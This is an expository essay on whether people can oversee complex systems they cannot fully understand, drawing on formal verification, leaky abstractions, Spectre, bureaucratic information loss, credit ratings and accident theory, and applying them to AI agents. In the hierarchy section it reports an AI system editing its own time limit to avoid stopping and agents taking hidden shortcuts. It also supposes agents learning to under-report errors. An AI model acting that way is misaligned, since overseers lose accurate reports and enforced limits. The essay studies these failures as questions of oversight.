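Chips can also have many levels because small errors do not build up from one gate to the next. In one long-established family of 5-volt chips, a gate must keep the voltage below 0.4 when it outputs a zero, but must treat any input below 0.8 volts as a zero. The contract is deliberately stricter for outputs than for inputs, so a signal can pick up 0.4 volts of interference on the way and the next gate will still send out a clean zero. A chain of written summaries has no comparable step that removes small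 errors.

Hardly anyone understands all five levels in detail. The shop's programmer can rely on the addition without understanding the level below because other people have tested each level or proved it correct, and because it has worked in countless programs before. Overseers could rely on AI-written modules in the same way, but only if those modules were checked too, since dividing a system into levels doesn't by itself make it trustworthy.

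Tests and proofs also offer different amounts of assurance. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah reported that randomly generated test programs had exposed more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers, including widely used ones. CompCert, one of the compilers they tested, had a proof of correctness for most of its stages. They found errors in its unproved parts but no wrong translations in the proved parts.

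### What a proof covers

The best-known proof about working system software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs apart. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced that they had proved its roughly 8,700 lines of C code correct. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code, and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools. A program called a proof assistant checked every logical step. Testing had already found 16 defects in the kernel, and the proof effort found another 144.

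Klein and colleagues proved that the code never does anything its specification forbids. They assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code, the handling of the processor's caches and the hardware were all correct. Researchers later dropped the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking its output directly. A person can read the list of assumptions in a minute and know where a failure could still come from.

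The specification takes longer to read, with about 4,900 lines of formal notation, more than half as many as the code. Someone who cannot follow it does not know what the proof establishes. Researchers partly addressed this by proving simpler statements about it, such as that one program cannot alter another's data without permission. An overseer can understand such a statement, though it covers much less than the full specification.

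Mathematics is a more favorable case, because the statement of a theorem is often far shorter than its proof. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write the statement, the definitions and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks each step. A reader who trusts that program can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions it uses.

Thomas Hales formalized his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, because people could not fully check it. The work lasted from 2003 to 2014, according to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*. In February 2026, Maryna Viazovska and others used AI to finish formalizing her proofs of similar results in 8 and 24 dimensions. Without AI, translating a proof into formal language can take months or years, according to Scientific American.

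Readers still have to be careful with the definitions. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, a convention that makes formulas easier to handle. Someone who doesn't know this could misread a theorem that involves division, even if its proof is correct.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The manuscripts belonged to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

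The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI revised another 14. It credited an internal audit with finding the problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites a report that experts had detected it.

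By late November, about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thought that some of the proofs not checked in Lean would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

For those results, someone has to read the proof, and there are few suitable readers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have given mathematicians something to rely on while they worked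 through the rest.

A Lean proof can also fail to support the text that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and published it both as a paper and in Lean. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that an estimate in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the corresponding one in the Lean code. The machine check therefore does not guarantee that the written argument is correct.

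Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the mismatch is probably not fatal, because the Lean code appears to contain its own valid solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean version may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why it is true is following an argument that no machine has checked. An overseer could be in the same position when reading a clear explanation of how a verified AI-written program works.

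Formal proofs also do not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. When OpenAI claimed on October 26 to have disproved a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems, it published a Lean version with the proof. Three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the assumption in 1999, still agreed to examine the proof, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI also announced a 1,147-page proof in quantum physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

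### How modular real code is

Most software has not been formally verified, and the people who maintain it rely on changes staying inside a module. *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), by Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin, measures how far this holds by comparing the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. The paper maps which source files depend on which others, then calculates the share of files that a change to an average file could reach, directly or through a chain of dependencies. It calls this share the propagation cost.

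In an early version of Mozilla, the propagation cost, or the share of files that a change to an average file could affect, was about 17 percent, against 5 percent in a version of Linux of similar size. Each had roughly 1,700 files, so such a change could affect nearly 300 files in Mozilla and about 90 in Linux. Mozilla's developers then reorganized their code and brought the figure below 3 percent within a year, which showed that a browser did not have to be so poorly structured.

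The measure counts the places a change could spread to, but most changes do not spread that far. It also misses dependencies that do not appear in the code, such as two modules that both assume prices are in dollars.

Linux came from volunteers scattered around the world and Mozilla from a company, which may explain why their designs differ. In 1968, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own patterns of communication. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, tested this by comparing pairs of products that do the same job, one from an open-source community and one from a more tightly organized team. In every pair, the open-source product was significantly more modular, and a change could spread up to eight times as far in the other product.

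People who share an office can ask each other about hidden details, so they need a clean interface less than strangers do. But modularity could also be the cause, because a project may attract distant volunteers only if it is already modular. If the communication explanation is right, a company might get more modular code from AI agents by limiting what each can see of the others' work, though the comparison of human teams doesn't show that agents would respond this way.

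Even well-organized programs can contain a large region without levels. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak, in *Hidden Structure*, mapped a large sample of software releases and found that most had a core of components that depend on each other in a circle, so none sits below the others. A programmer who follows the dependencies of one component in the core eventually has to look at all the others.

Researchers could easily calculate the propagation cost of AI-written code, since they would need only the source files, but the nearest available evidence is about copying. GitClear, a company that sells code-analysis software, reported in 2025 that copied lines had grown from about 8 to 12 percent of all changed lines between 2021 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganizing code for reuse, fell from about 25 percent to under 10. Copying undermines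 information hiding because a decision copied into five places has to be changed in all of them. But GitClear's figures combine human and AI work, so they do not show that AI caused the shift, and they predate the systems that write most of Anthropic's code today.

### The law of leaky abstractions

A leak occurs when a hidden detail affects a level that was supposed to be free of it. The programmer Joel Spolsky popularized the term in 2002 with *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, a post on his blog Joel on Software. His law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky".

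His main example is TCP, the method that computers use to send web pages and email reliably over the internet. TCP is built on a more basic method, IP, which may lose messages, damage them or deliver them in the wrong order. TCP hides this by checking what arrives and sending missing pieces again. But nothing gets through if the network cable is broken, and on an overloaded network everything arrives very slowly. In both cases, the user notices a problem in the underlying network that TCP was supposed to hide.

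Spolsky's other well-known example is SQL, a language for requesting information from databases. A programmer describes the records she wants, and the database works out how to find them. Suppose she asks for records in which *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*. Adding the condition that *a* equals *c* cannot change the answer, because it follows from the other two, but it makes the search much faster on some databases. To find out why a request is slow, the programmer has to study how the database searches for records, which SQL was meant to make unnecessary.

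Spolsky concluded that abstractions "save us time working, but they don't save us time learning". He thought this was why becoming a good programmer kept getting harder even as the tools improved. A programmer may work quickly with high-level tools for months and then spend two weeks on a problem caused by one leak. If he is right, layers let an overseer handle more most of the time, but someone still needs to know the lower levels for when an abstraction leaks.

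Another programmer, Jeff Atwood, replied in *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* on his blog, Coding Horror. He agreed that nearly all good abstractions leak, and gave an example from a tool that writes SQL queries for the programmer. Fetching 48 posts with the tool's usual query took 827 milliseconds. Fetching only their identification numbers took 260 milliseconds, and looking up each post separately added 3 milliseconds per post, for a total of 404 milliseconds. The second method looked like more work but was about twice as fast, for reasons inside the database.

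Atwood kept using the tool anyway because it catches mistakes early and makes code easier to write, and he could write his own SQL wherever measurements showed that speed mattered. He thought programmers should ask whether they are better off with an abstraction than without it. This is a sensible standard for programmers who can return to the lower level when they need to. An overseer who cannot do so still benefits most of the time but has no remedy for a leak.

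### Right results, revealing delays

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two groups of security flaws that together affected most processors then in use. Modern processors save time by starting instructions before it is certain that the program will need them. If the work turns out to be unnecessary, the processor discards the results, and the program ends up with the values that the instruction set specifies. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory, and these traces affect how long later operations take. By measuring the delays, a program could infer data it had no permission to read.

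The chips had still produced the results the instruction set guaranteed, but it guaranteed nothing about timing, and security had come to depend on timing without most programmers noticing. Proofs about software also cover only the behavior they specify. The 2013 proof that seL4 can keep one program's data confidential from another explicitly excluded information that leaks through timing.

Spolsky's law is hard to test as worded, because a defender can call any counterexample trivial. Atwood's post includes one possible counterexample, software for arithmetic on very large whole numbers, which gives the same answer however the processor multiplies. But its speed varies between processors, and attackers have recovered secret cryptographic keys by timing such calculations. An abstraction that is free of leaks for someone who needs only the answer can therefore be dangerous for someone who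 also needs secrecy.

How often an abstraction leaks also matters. Cosmic rays occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, so even the addition in the shop's program is not perfectly isolated from physics. Most programmers will never have to deal with this, partly because many servers use memory that detects and corrects such errors. A flipped bit and a database that slows down every week both count as leaks under the law, but the database deserves more of an overseer's attention.

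Engineers can respond to a known leak by promising more in the interface. The processor designers Arm and Intel now document modes in which the time taken by certain instructions does not depend on the data. Programmers who write cryptographic software can rely on this without knowing how the circuits achieve it. This promise prevents the designers from using some shortcuts for those instructions, just as Parnas's unnecessary promise about the order of lines limited his program. Promising everything would be impractical, so engineers have to decide which properties the level above needs.

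### Finding a leak from above

Someone who knows nothing about the level below can still notice a wrong result by comparing it with a second answer. In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely was doing calculations with prime numbers when a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor gave answers that disagreed with those of older machines. Intel had left five entries out of a table that the processor used for division, an error that cost the company $475 million.

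An overseer could create such comparisons on purpose by having several AI systems build the same module and checking where their outputs differ. An experiment from 1986 suggests that this would miss errors that the systems share. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently and ran a million tests on each version. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Copies of one AI model would probably share even more mistakes.

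A test that compared only outputs would have passed every processor affected by Spectre, because the outputs were correct. Processors had worked ahead in this way since the 1990s, but it took about two decades for several groups of researchers to independently find the flaws. They knew how caches work and thought of measuring something that the contract did not cover. AI systems may become good at this kind of search, and could search far more code than people can read. But if no person knows the level below, perhaps because programmers have stopped learning it, people will have trouble judging whether a search that found nothing had measured the right things.

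## Reports, prices and delegation in organizations and economies

Organizations also divide work into parts with interfaces, but the parts are people, who misremember, leave out bad news and pursue their own goals. The premise that people already oversee systems beyond their understanding depends on how accurately those below them report and how faithfully they carry out instructions, and on whether anyone at the top can tell when they don't.

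### Losses on the way up and down

A summary tree is a set of reports in which each report condenses several reports from the level below. If six managers in a chain each pass on half of what they receive, 64 pages of observations become one page. This isn't necessarily a loss, because the director wanted a summary. Total sales can still be exact after six steps, since each manager only has to add up the figures from below. But a remark that customers dislike a new product can't be added up, so each manager has to decide whether to repeat it.

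In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), Downs argued that officials inevitably distort their reports, partly out of self-interest, and that the distortions often accumulate. The people at the top of a tall hierarchy may get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. They can't fix this by asking for everything in full, because the longer the messages, the fewer people an official can hear from (Downs, *Inside Bureaucracy*, 1967, as reported in Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, 1999).

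Honest people distort messages too. A lecturer writing for Econlib told his Louisiana students, who had hardly ever seen snow, that a blizzard in Massachusetts was a "hurricane with snow". They understood how serious it was, but anyone who took the phrase literally would have misunderstood the weather. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each copying the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was recognizably a cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Bartlett's observation that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet participants could be quite satisfied that they had left out nothing essential. Unlike Bartlett's participants, a manager in a company can forward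 the original document.

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) models how such losses limit the size of a company. In the model, a subordinate carries out a fraction α of what the superior intended. If α is the same at every step, an organization with *n* levels carries out α^(*n* − 1) of the top manager's intentions.

| Steps between top and bottom | α = 0.90 | α = 0.95 | α = 0.99 |
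|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 9 | 39% | 63% | 91% |
| 19 | 14% | 38% | 83% |

Suppose that a worker costs $100 a day, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce $150 of value by doing exactly what the owner wants. With α at 0.9, the value falls to $109 after three steps and $98 after four. With a span of ten, the owner makes the most money with three steps and 1,000 workers, and loses money by adding a fourth. *Bureaucratic limits of firm size* (Canback, 2003) provides some evidence of this effect in 784 large American manufacturers. Bureaucratic costs reduced their growth and profitability, although the advantages of size worked in the opposite direction.

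Self-interest may be a cause as well as garbled messages. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, derive a similar limit by assuming that managers know more than owners about what the firm can do and use that knowledge to their own advantage. In that case, clearer communication would not solve the problem, because managers would still have a reason to withhold what they know.

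The bottom rows of the table correspond to a real hierarchy. Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, counted nine formal layers above a nurse in an American veterans' hospital in 2002, and nineteen including informal gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff. If each of nineteen steps kept 90 percent of the department head's intent, only 14 percent would reach the nurse. Yet most nurses give patients the right medicine. Perhaps each step keeps much more than 90 percent, but it seems more likely that nurses rely mainly on their training and professional standards, and would do most of their work the same way without orders from Washington. If so, the hospital's everyday success is weak evidence of how well the people at the top oversee it.

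Some economists doubt that losses have to accumulate. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could keep errors under control however long the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. This is a good reply if a manager has only the copy, but a manager who can also visit the factory can correct a bad report. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that hierarchy sets no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this depends on implausible assumptions.

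They also make a stronger claim. In their simulation, the quality of communication changes over time, and every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. By "uncontrollable" they mean that the people in charge no longer have the information they would need to find out what is wrong. The simulation shows that a model organization can decay in this way, but it doesn't show how long this would take in a real one.

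Rogger and Somani's *Hierarchy and Information* compared public officials' beliefs with objective data and found that 49 percent of the officials were wrong by at least half of the true figure. Short briefings reduced the errors by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Passing on only the hard problems

A manager doesn't need a report on every task if workers ask for help when they need it. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models a firm this way. Production workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists, who learn to solve the rarer or harder ones. This arrangement makes sense when it is hard to find out who can solve a given problem.

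If workers each meet one problem an hour and pass a fraction *q* of their problems to a specialist who needs *h* hours for each, one specialist can serve 1/(*qh*) workers. If they pass on 10 percent and each problem takes the specialist six minutes, that is 100 workers. If each level solves 90 percent of the problems it receives, only one in a thousand reaches the fourth level.

Because AI agents work so quickly, they could make this much harder for people. Suppose each agent meets a problem every minute and needs a person's help with one in a thousand, and each answer takes 15 minutes. One person could then serve about 67 agents. The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's internal platform would need around 450 people answering questions without a break.

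The people at the top of such a firm understand the rare problems, and may know little about the routine work. They also depend on workers to recognize problems that the workers can't solve themselves. In 2024, the company Sakana AI tested The AI Scientist, a system meant to do research from start to finish. The system was supposed to stop and report when an experiment ran past its time limit, but it sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses this example to show how an agent can reach a result by getting around a constraint. Today's agents are far more capable, but Passi and Singh think that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people become complacent and miss the occasional failure.

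### Ways around the chain

Downs thought senior officials need duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though these look inefficient, to find out how distorted the official reports are. Staff at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix, for example, had reported short waiting times, a figure that counted toward senior managers' pay. In 2014 the department's inspector general examined the records of 226 patients and found an average wait of 115 days, while the hospital had reported 24. About 1,700 veterans who were waiting for an appointment were missing from the official list. The problem could not have been found in the official figures, and it came to light because a doctor who had worked at the hospital contacted the inspector general and the press.

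A second chain of command can, in theory, help a great deal. If a message has a 59 percent chance of surviving one chain, it has an 83 percent chance of surviving at least one of two independent chains. When the two versions disagree, the manager still has to work out which is right, and the chains are not independent if both start with the same clerk. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate dual hierarchies, mentoring and stronger links between superiors and subordinates, in organizations of three to eleven levels.

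Removing levels also shortens the chain, but each manager then has more people to supervise. A firm of 15,625 workers has six steps if each manager supervises five people, and three if each supervises 25. If 90 percent of a manager's intentions are carried out at each step, the six-step firm carries out 53 percent of the top manager's intentions. The three-step firm does better only if more than 81 percent are carried out at each step.

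Audits let overseers influence all of the work by checking a small part of it. Suppose an employee can gain $100 from a false expense claim and auditors check one claim in a hundred. Cheating isn't worthwhile if getting caught costs more than $9,900, and losing a job costs most people more than that. The auditors don't need to understand the employee's work beyond the receipts.

However, people also change their behavior in ways the auditors did not intend. Chicago Booth's *From 2005* (2005) gives the example of a police officer who avoids complaints by not making an arrest. It also cites a newspaper report from 2000 that US tax investigations had dropped sharply after oversight of tax auditors increased. In both cases, complaints would fall while the work got worse. Downs observed that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another, so the checkers need oversight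 too.

### What a price leaves out

No one oversees a whole market the way a director oversees a company. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek explained how prices let people coordinate anyway. Suppose tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a mine has closed. The price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without knowing which of these happened. The price works as an interface, letting a company that makes cans respond to the shortage without knowing anything about mining.

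Some decisions depend on why a price rose. If a strike has closed a mine for two weeks, a can maker should wait, but if the mine is exhausted, it may be worth building a factory that uses aluminum. Futures markets, where people agree today on a price for later delivery, supply some of the missing information. A price can also leave out costs that neither buyer nor seller pays, such as damage from a polluted river.

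Hayek used this argument against central planning. He thought planners could never collect the knowledge they needed, because much of it concerns particular times and places, and statistics lump together goods that differ in location and quality. His argument therefore counts against citing markets as proof that people can oversee enormous systems. Manufacturers save the right amount of tin because each understands a small part of the economy, and nobody has to understand or direct the whole.

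### Triple-A ratings before 2008

A credit rating summarizes a bond's credit risk in a few letters, so that investors can buy the bond without examining the loans behind it. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on the payments in slices. The lowest slices absorbed losses first, and the highest usually received the top rating, triple-A. Banks then pooled lower slices from many such deals and divided these pools into new slices. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that about 80 percent of these repackaged securities also received triple-A ratings.

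The top slice is safe only if the mortgages don't default together. Suppose a pool has 100 mortgages, each with a 5 percent chance of default, and the top slice loses money if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about one in 50 million. Suppose instead that house prices fall in one year out of 20, and each mortgage then has a 43 percent chance of default, compared with 3 percent in other years. The average chance is still 5 percent, but the top slice loses money about one year in 20. Someone who knows only the average chance of default can't distinguish the two pools.

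Moody's, one of the three main rating agencies, gave nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities its triple-A rating between 2000 and 2007. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The commission found that Moody's had not given more weight to a possible fall in house prices as those prices reached unprecedented levels. It also blamed pressure from the financial firms that paid for the ratings.

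A security can be downgraded without losing money. Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig studied the original mortgage securities, excluding the repackaged ones, and found that those rated triple-A had lost only 2.3 percent on average by 2013. Still, investors had bought them as nearly risk-free, and many could not sell them or borrow against them during the crisis. Bank regulators also relied on ratings, letting banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. The regulators therefore had no independent check on the summary the banks were using, and the same mistaken assumption about house prices affected both.

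### When people respond to the policy

Aggregate figures are a risky basis for policy because house buyers, banks and workers change their plans when they expect the government to act. Robert Lucas made this point in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and economists now call it the Lucas critique. A statistical relation between aggregates reflects decisions people made under the old policy. If the government changes the policy to exploit the relation, people may decide differently, and the relation can break.

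The best-known example is the Phillips curve. In 1958, A. W. Phillips reported that over almost a century, wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was low. Some economists concluded that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected in the late 1960s that this works only while inflation surprises people. Once workers expect higher prices, they ask for higher wages, and firms no longer have a reason to hire more of them.

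We can see this in a simple model where unemployment is 6 percent when people forecast inflation correctly, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the policy | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| First year of the policy | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| After people adjust | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| A second attempt | 6% | 10% | 4% |

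An official who had studied only the first two rows would expect 6 percent inflation to keep unemployment at 4 percent permanently. In the United States, unemployment was 3.5 percent in 1969, with inflation at about 5.5 percent. By 1975, unemployment was 8.5 percent and inflation was 9.1 percent. A jump in oil prices was partly responsible, so this episode is an imperfect test of that expectation.

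Economists responded by building models in which people form expectations about policy, but when Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested several models on US data in 1999, they found that some of the new ones were less stable than older ones of the kind Lucas had criticized. Lucas showed that a relation can break when policy changes, but economists need data to find out how often and how badly this happens.

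In the building example, heat flowed through the walls the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it. A faithful abstraction of an economy must also predict how people will respond once they learn that officials are using it, which is harder. The same may be true for AI agents. If a company trains its agents to lower a reported error count, they may learn to report fewer errors rather than make fewer, and the count will stop tracking the quality of their work.

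### If nobody works at the lower levels

The doctor in Phoenix worked among the patients and so could see that the official waiting times were false. Human organizations have people at every level who see the work firsthand. A director doesn't understand nursing, but a head nurse does, and they mean the same thing by "urgent". Many managers once did the work they now supervise, so they can tell when a figure is implausible. The organization as a whole can understand far more than its director, and an outsider who wants to check a report can find someone to ask.

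An AI-run company might have nobody who understands how it now does its scheduling, purchasing or accounting. Its agents might sort customers into categories that have no human name. Passi and Singh point out that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal. They studied a computational biology lab that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks, and found cases in which an agent seemed to have finished a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Biologists could discover this because they knew how the analysis should be done. People without that knowledge may be blamed for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

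However, AI workers are much easier to examine than human ones. The inspectors in Phoenix had to reconstruct what happened to 226 patients, while a company with complete logs could recalculate every waiting time overnight. It could give a thousand copies of an agent the same case with one detail changed and see which details affect the decision. It could also plant false invoices every day and measure how many the agents catch, or question an agent about its work at any hour. Doing this with human employees would cost far more, and they would object to most of it. But an agent's account of its own work may be wrong, and a log can show what the agent did without showing whether its method was sound.

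A company can replace a careless accountant with someone more careful, but another copy of the same AI model will probably make the same mistakes. The company has to change the model or its instructions instead, which corrects every copy at once. Rival sources are also less useful when they are copies of one model, because they are likely to share its errors.

Salgado-Criado (2025) argues in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* that people should decide what oversight has to achieve before deciding who should do it. He would use machines wherever they are faster, more reliable, cheaper and more precise than people, and he notes that operators' errors contributed to several nuclear accidents. This rule is reasonable for preventing accidents, but people who want to keep understanding the system will sometimes need to do work that a machine could do better, much as a manager learns a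 business by working in it.

### Understanding and control by results

Much existing oversight requires little understanding of how the work is done. Shareholders can vote out directors after years of losses, and a board can dismiss a chief executive without knowing which decision caused them. This control by results works when people can see a bad result in time, know whom to replace, and can recover from the damage. The first condition did not hold at the Phoenix hospital for as long as its managers controlled the figures.

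It also depends on a good measure of success. Companies can use profits, but many public bodies sell nothing, so their supervisors may promote people for flattery, seniority or popularity, as Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* explains in a discussion of the economist Gordon Tullock. An AI-run company could still be judged by its profits, although these would not include harm to anyone outside the company.

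Governments can push an economy in a chosen direction. In the early 1980s, the US central bank kept interest rates very high to reduce inflation. Inflation fell from 13.5 percent in 1980 to 3.2 percent in 1983, while unemployment rose as high as 10.8 percent. Forecasting has a much worse record. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 and found that forecasters underestimated recessions by a wide margin until the year of the recession was almost over, and that official forecasters did no better than private ones.

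Officials also mostly failed to find the fault in the mortgage market before 2008, though they kept the banking system from collapsing afterwards. So people oversee economies in a limited sense, by influencing a few aggregates and repairing some failures after they become visible. Most of the detailed understanding belongs to the people who run the mines, banks and hospitals, and an AI-run economy would not automatically have people in those positions.

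## Interactions that cross the boundaries between parts

A system can fail even when every report is accurate and every module does what its contract promises. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that the landing legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software treated this signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still descending. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact.

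Modules often interfere with each other by sharing a resource. Forty programs on one server may each respond within a second until midnight, when they all start their backups and slow each other down. Modules can also have conflicting goals, as when one AI agent adds servers to keep a website fast and another removes them to save money. Timing can also cause problems, as when two booking agents see that a hotel room is free and both sell it before either updates the record.

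Rules that are harmless separately can produce absurd results when they form a feedback loop. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology book. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, and the other charged 1.2706 times. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million. Either program would have set a sensible price if the other seller's price had been fixed.

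### Counting the combinations

Testing each module separately can't reveal such problems, and testing them in combination quickly becomes impractical. The table shows how long it would take to test a system of 40 modules at one hour per combination, in working years of 2,000 hours.

| Modules in each combination | Number of combinations | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 week |
| 2 | 780 | 20 weeks |
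| 3 | 9,880 | 5 years |
| 4 | 91,390 | 46 years |
| Any number from 2 to 40 | 1.1 trillion | 550 million years |

One test per combination may not be enough either, because the result can depend on the order of events. If two modules each take ten steps, those steps can interleave in 184,756 different orders.

However, one test can cover many combinations at once. For a program with 40 on/off settings, nine well-chosen tests include every combination of any two settings. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST examined failures in several kinds of software and found none that required more than six conditions to occur together. Most of the trillion possible combinations of all 40 settings are probably harmless, especially if the modules interact only weakly. But modules that run for months and react to each other are harder to test than settings, because some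 failures appear only after a long sequence of events.

### Proving that the promises fit together

Computer scientists developed assume-guarantee reasoning in the early 1980s as an alternative to testing combinations of modules. They prove that each module meets its guarantee, assuming the other modules meet theirs, then check that every assumption matches a guarantee. If each of 40 modules is guaranteed to use at most 2 percent of a server's memory, engineers know that together they use at most 80 percent, without having to test any pairs.

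The promises can depend on each other. Suppose a pump keeps water moving as long as the heater has not overheated, and the heater doesn't overheat as long as the water has kept moving. Relying on both promises is valid, despite seeming circular, if each depends only on what the other module has done so far. If both modules work at the start, both work a moment later, and so on indefinitely.

The same argument fails for promises that something will eventually happen. If two agents each promise to pay once the other has paid, both can keep their promises by never paying.

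As with seL4, a proof covers only what people specify, so the 40 memory limits don't prevent the modules from overloading the network. Engineers could have found the Mars Polar Lander's fault by this method only if someone had known about the false signal and included it in the contract for the legs. The contract for an AI agent is often unclear. An instruction such as "resolve customer complaints fairly" is too vague for anyone to prove that an agent follows it, or that another agent can safely rely on it.

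### Are some accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The systems he described have interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators can't see or can't immediately understand. They also have tight coupling, meaning that a change in one part quickly affects others, which leaves little time to intervene. Small failures can therefore combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

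Perrow thought adding safety devices could make this worse, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. A monitor connected to all 40 modules in the earlier example would add 40 pairs and 780 triples. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked coolant, and part of the core melted.

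He also saw a dilemma for managers. Tight coupling calls for central control and strict procedures, while interactive complexity calls for local operators who are free to improvise. He doubted that an organization could have both.

Other researchers studied organizations that seemed to manage it, including aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. They attributed the low number of accidents to shared safety goals, constant training, backups and the freedom of junior staff to act. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), these researchers shared the assumption that well-designed organizations can compensate for human weaknesses.

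Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war had occurred, which should have favored high-reliability theory, but he found many close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for example, radar operators reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two.

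Aviation is the best evidence for optimism. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that airline passengers' risk of dying per boarding fell worldwide from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But Dulac and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling between its parts. The designers divided the airspace into sectors, limited how controllers hand over aircraft from one sector to another, and kept planes far enough apart for people to correct mistakes.

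In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Helicopters and airliners had separate routes on the map, but investigators found that a helicopter on its permitted route could pass within about 75 feet of a plane landing on one of the runways.

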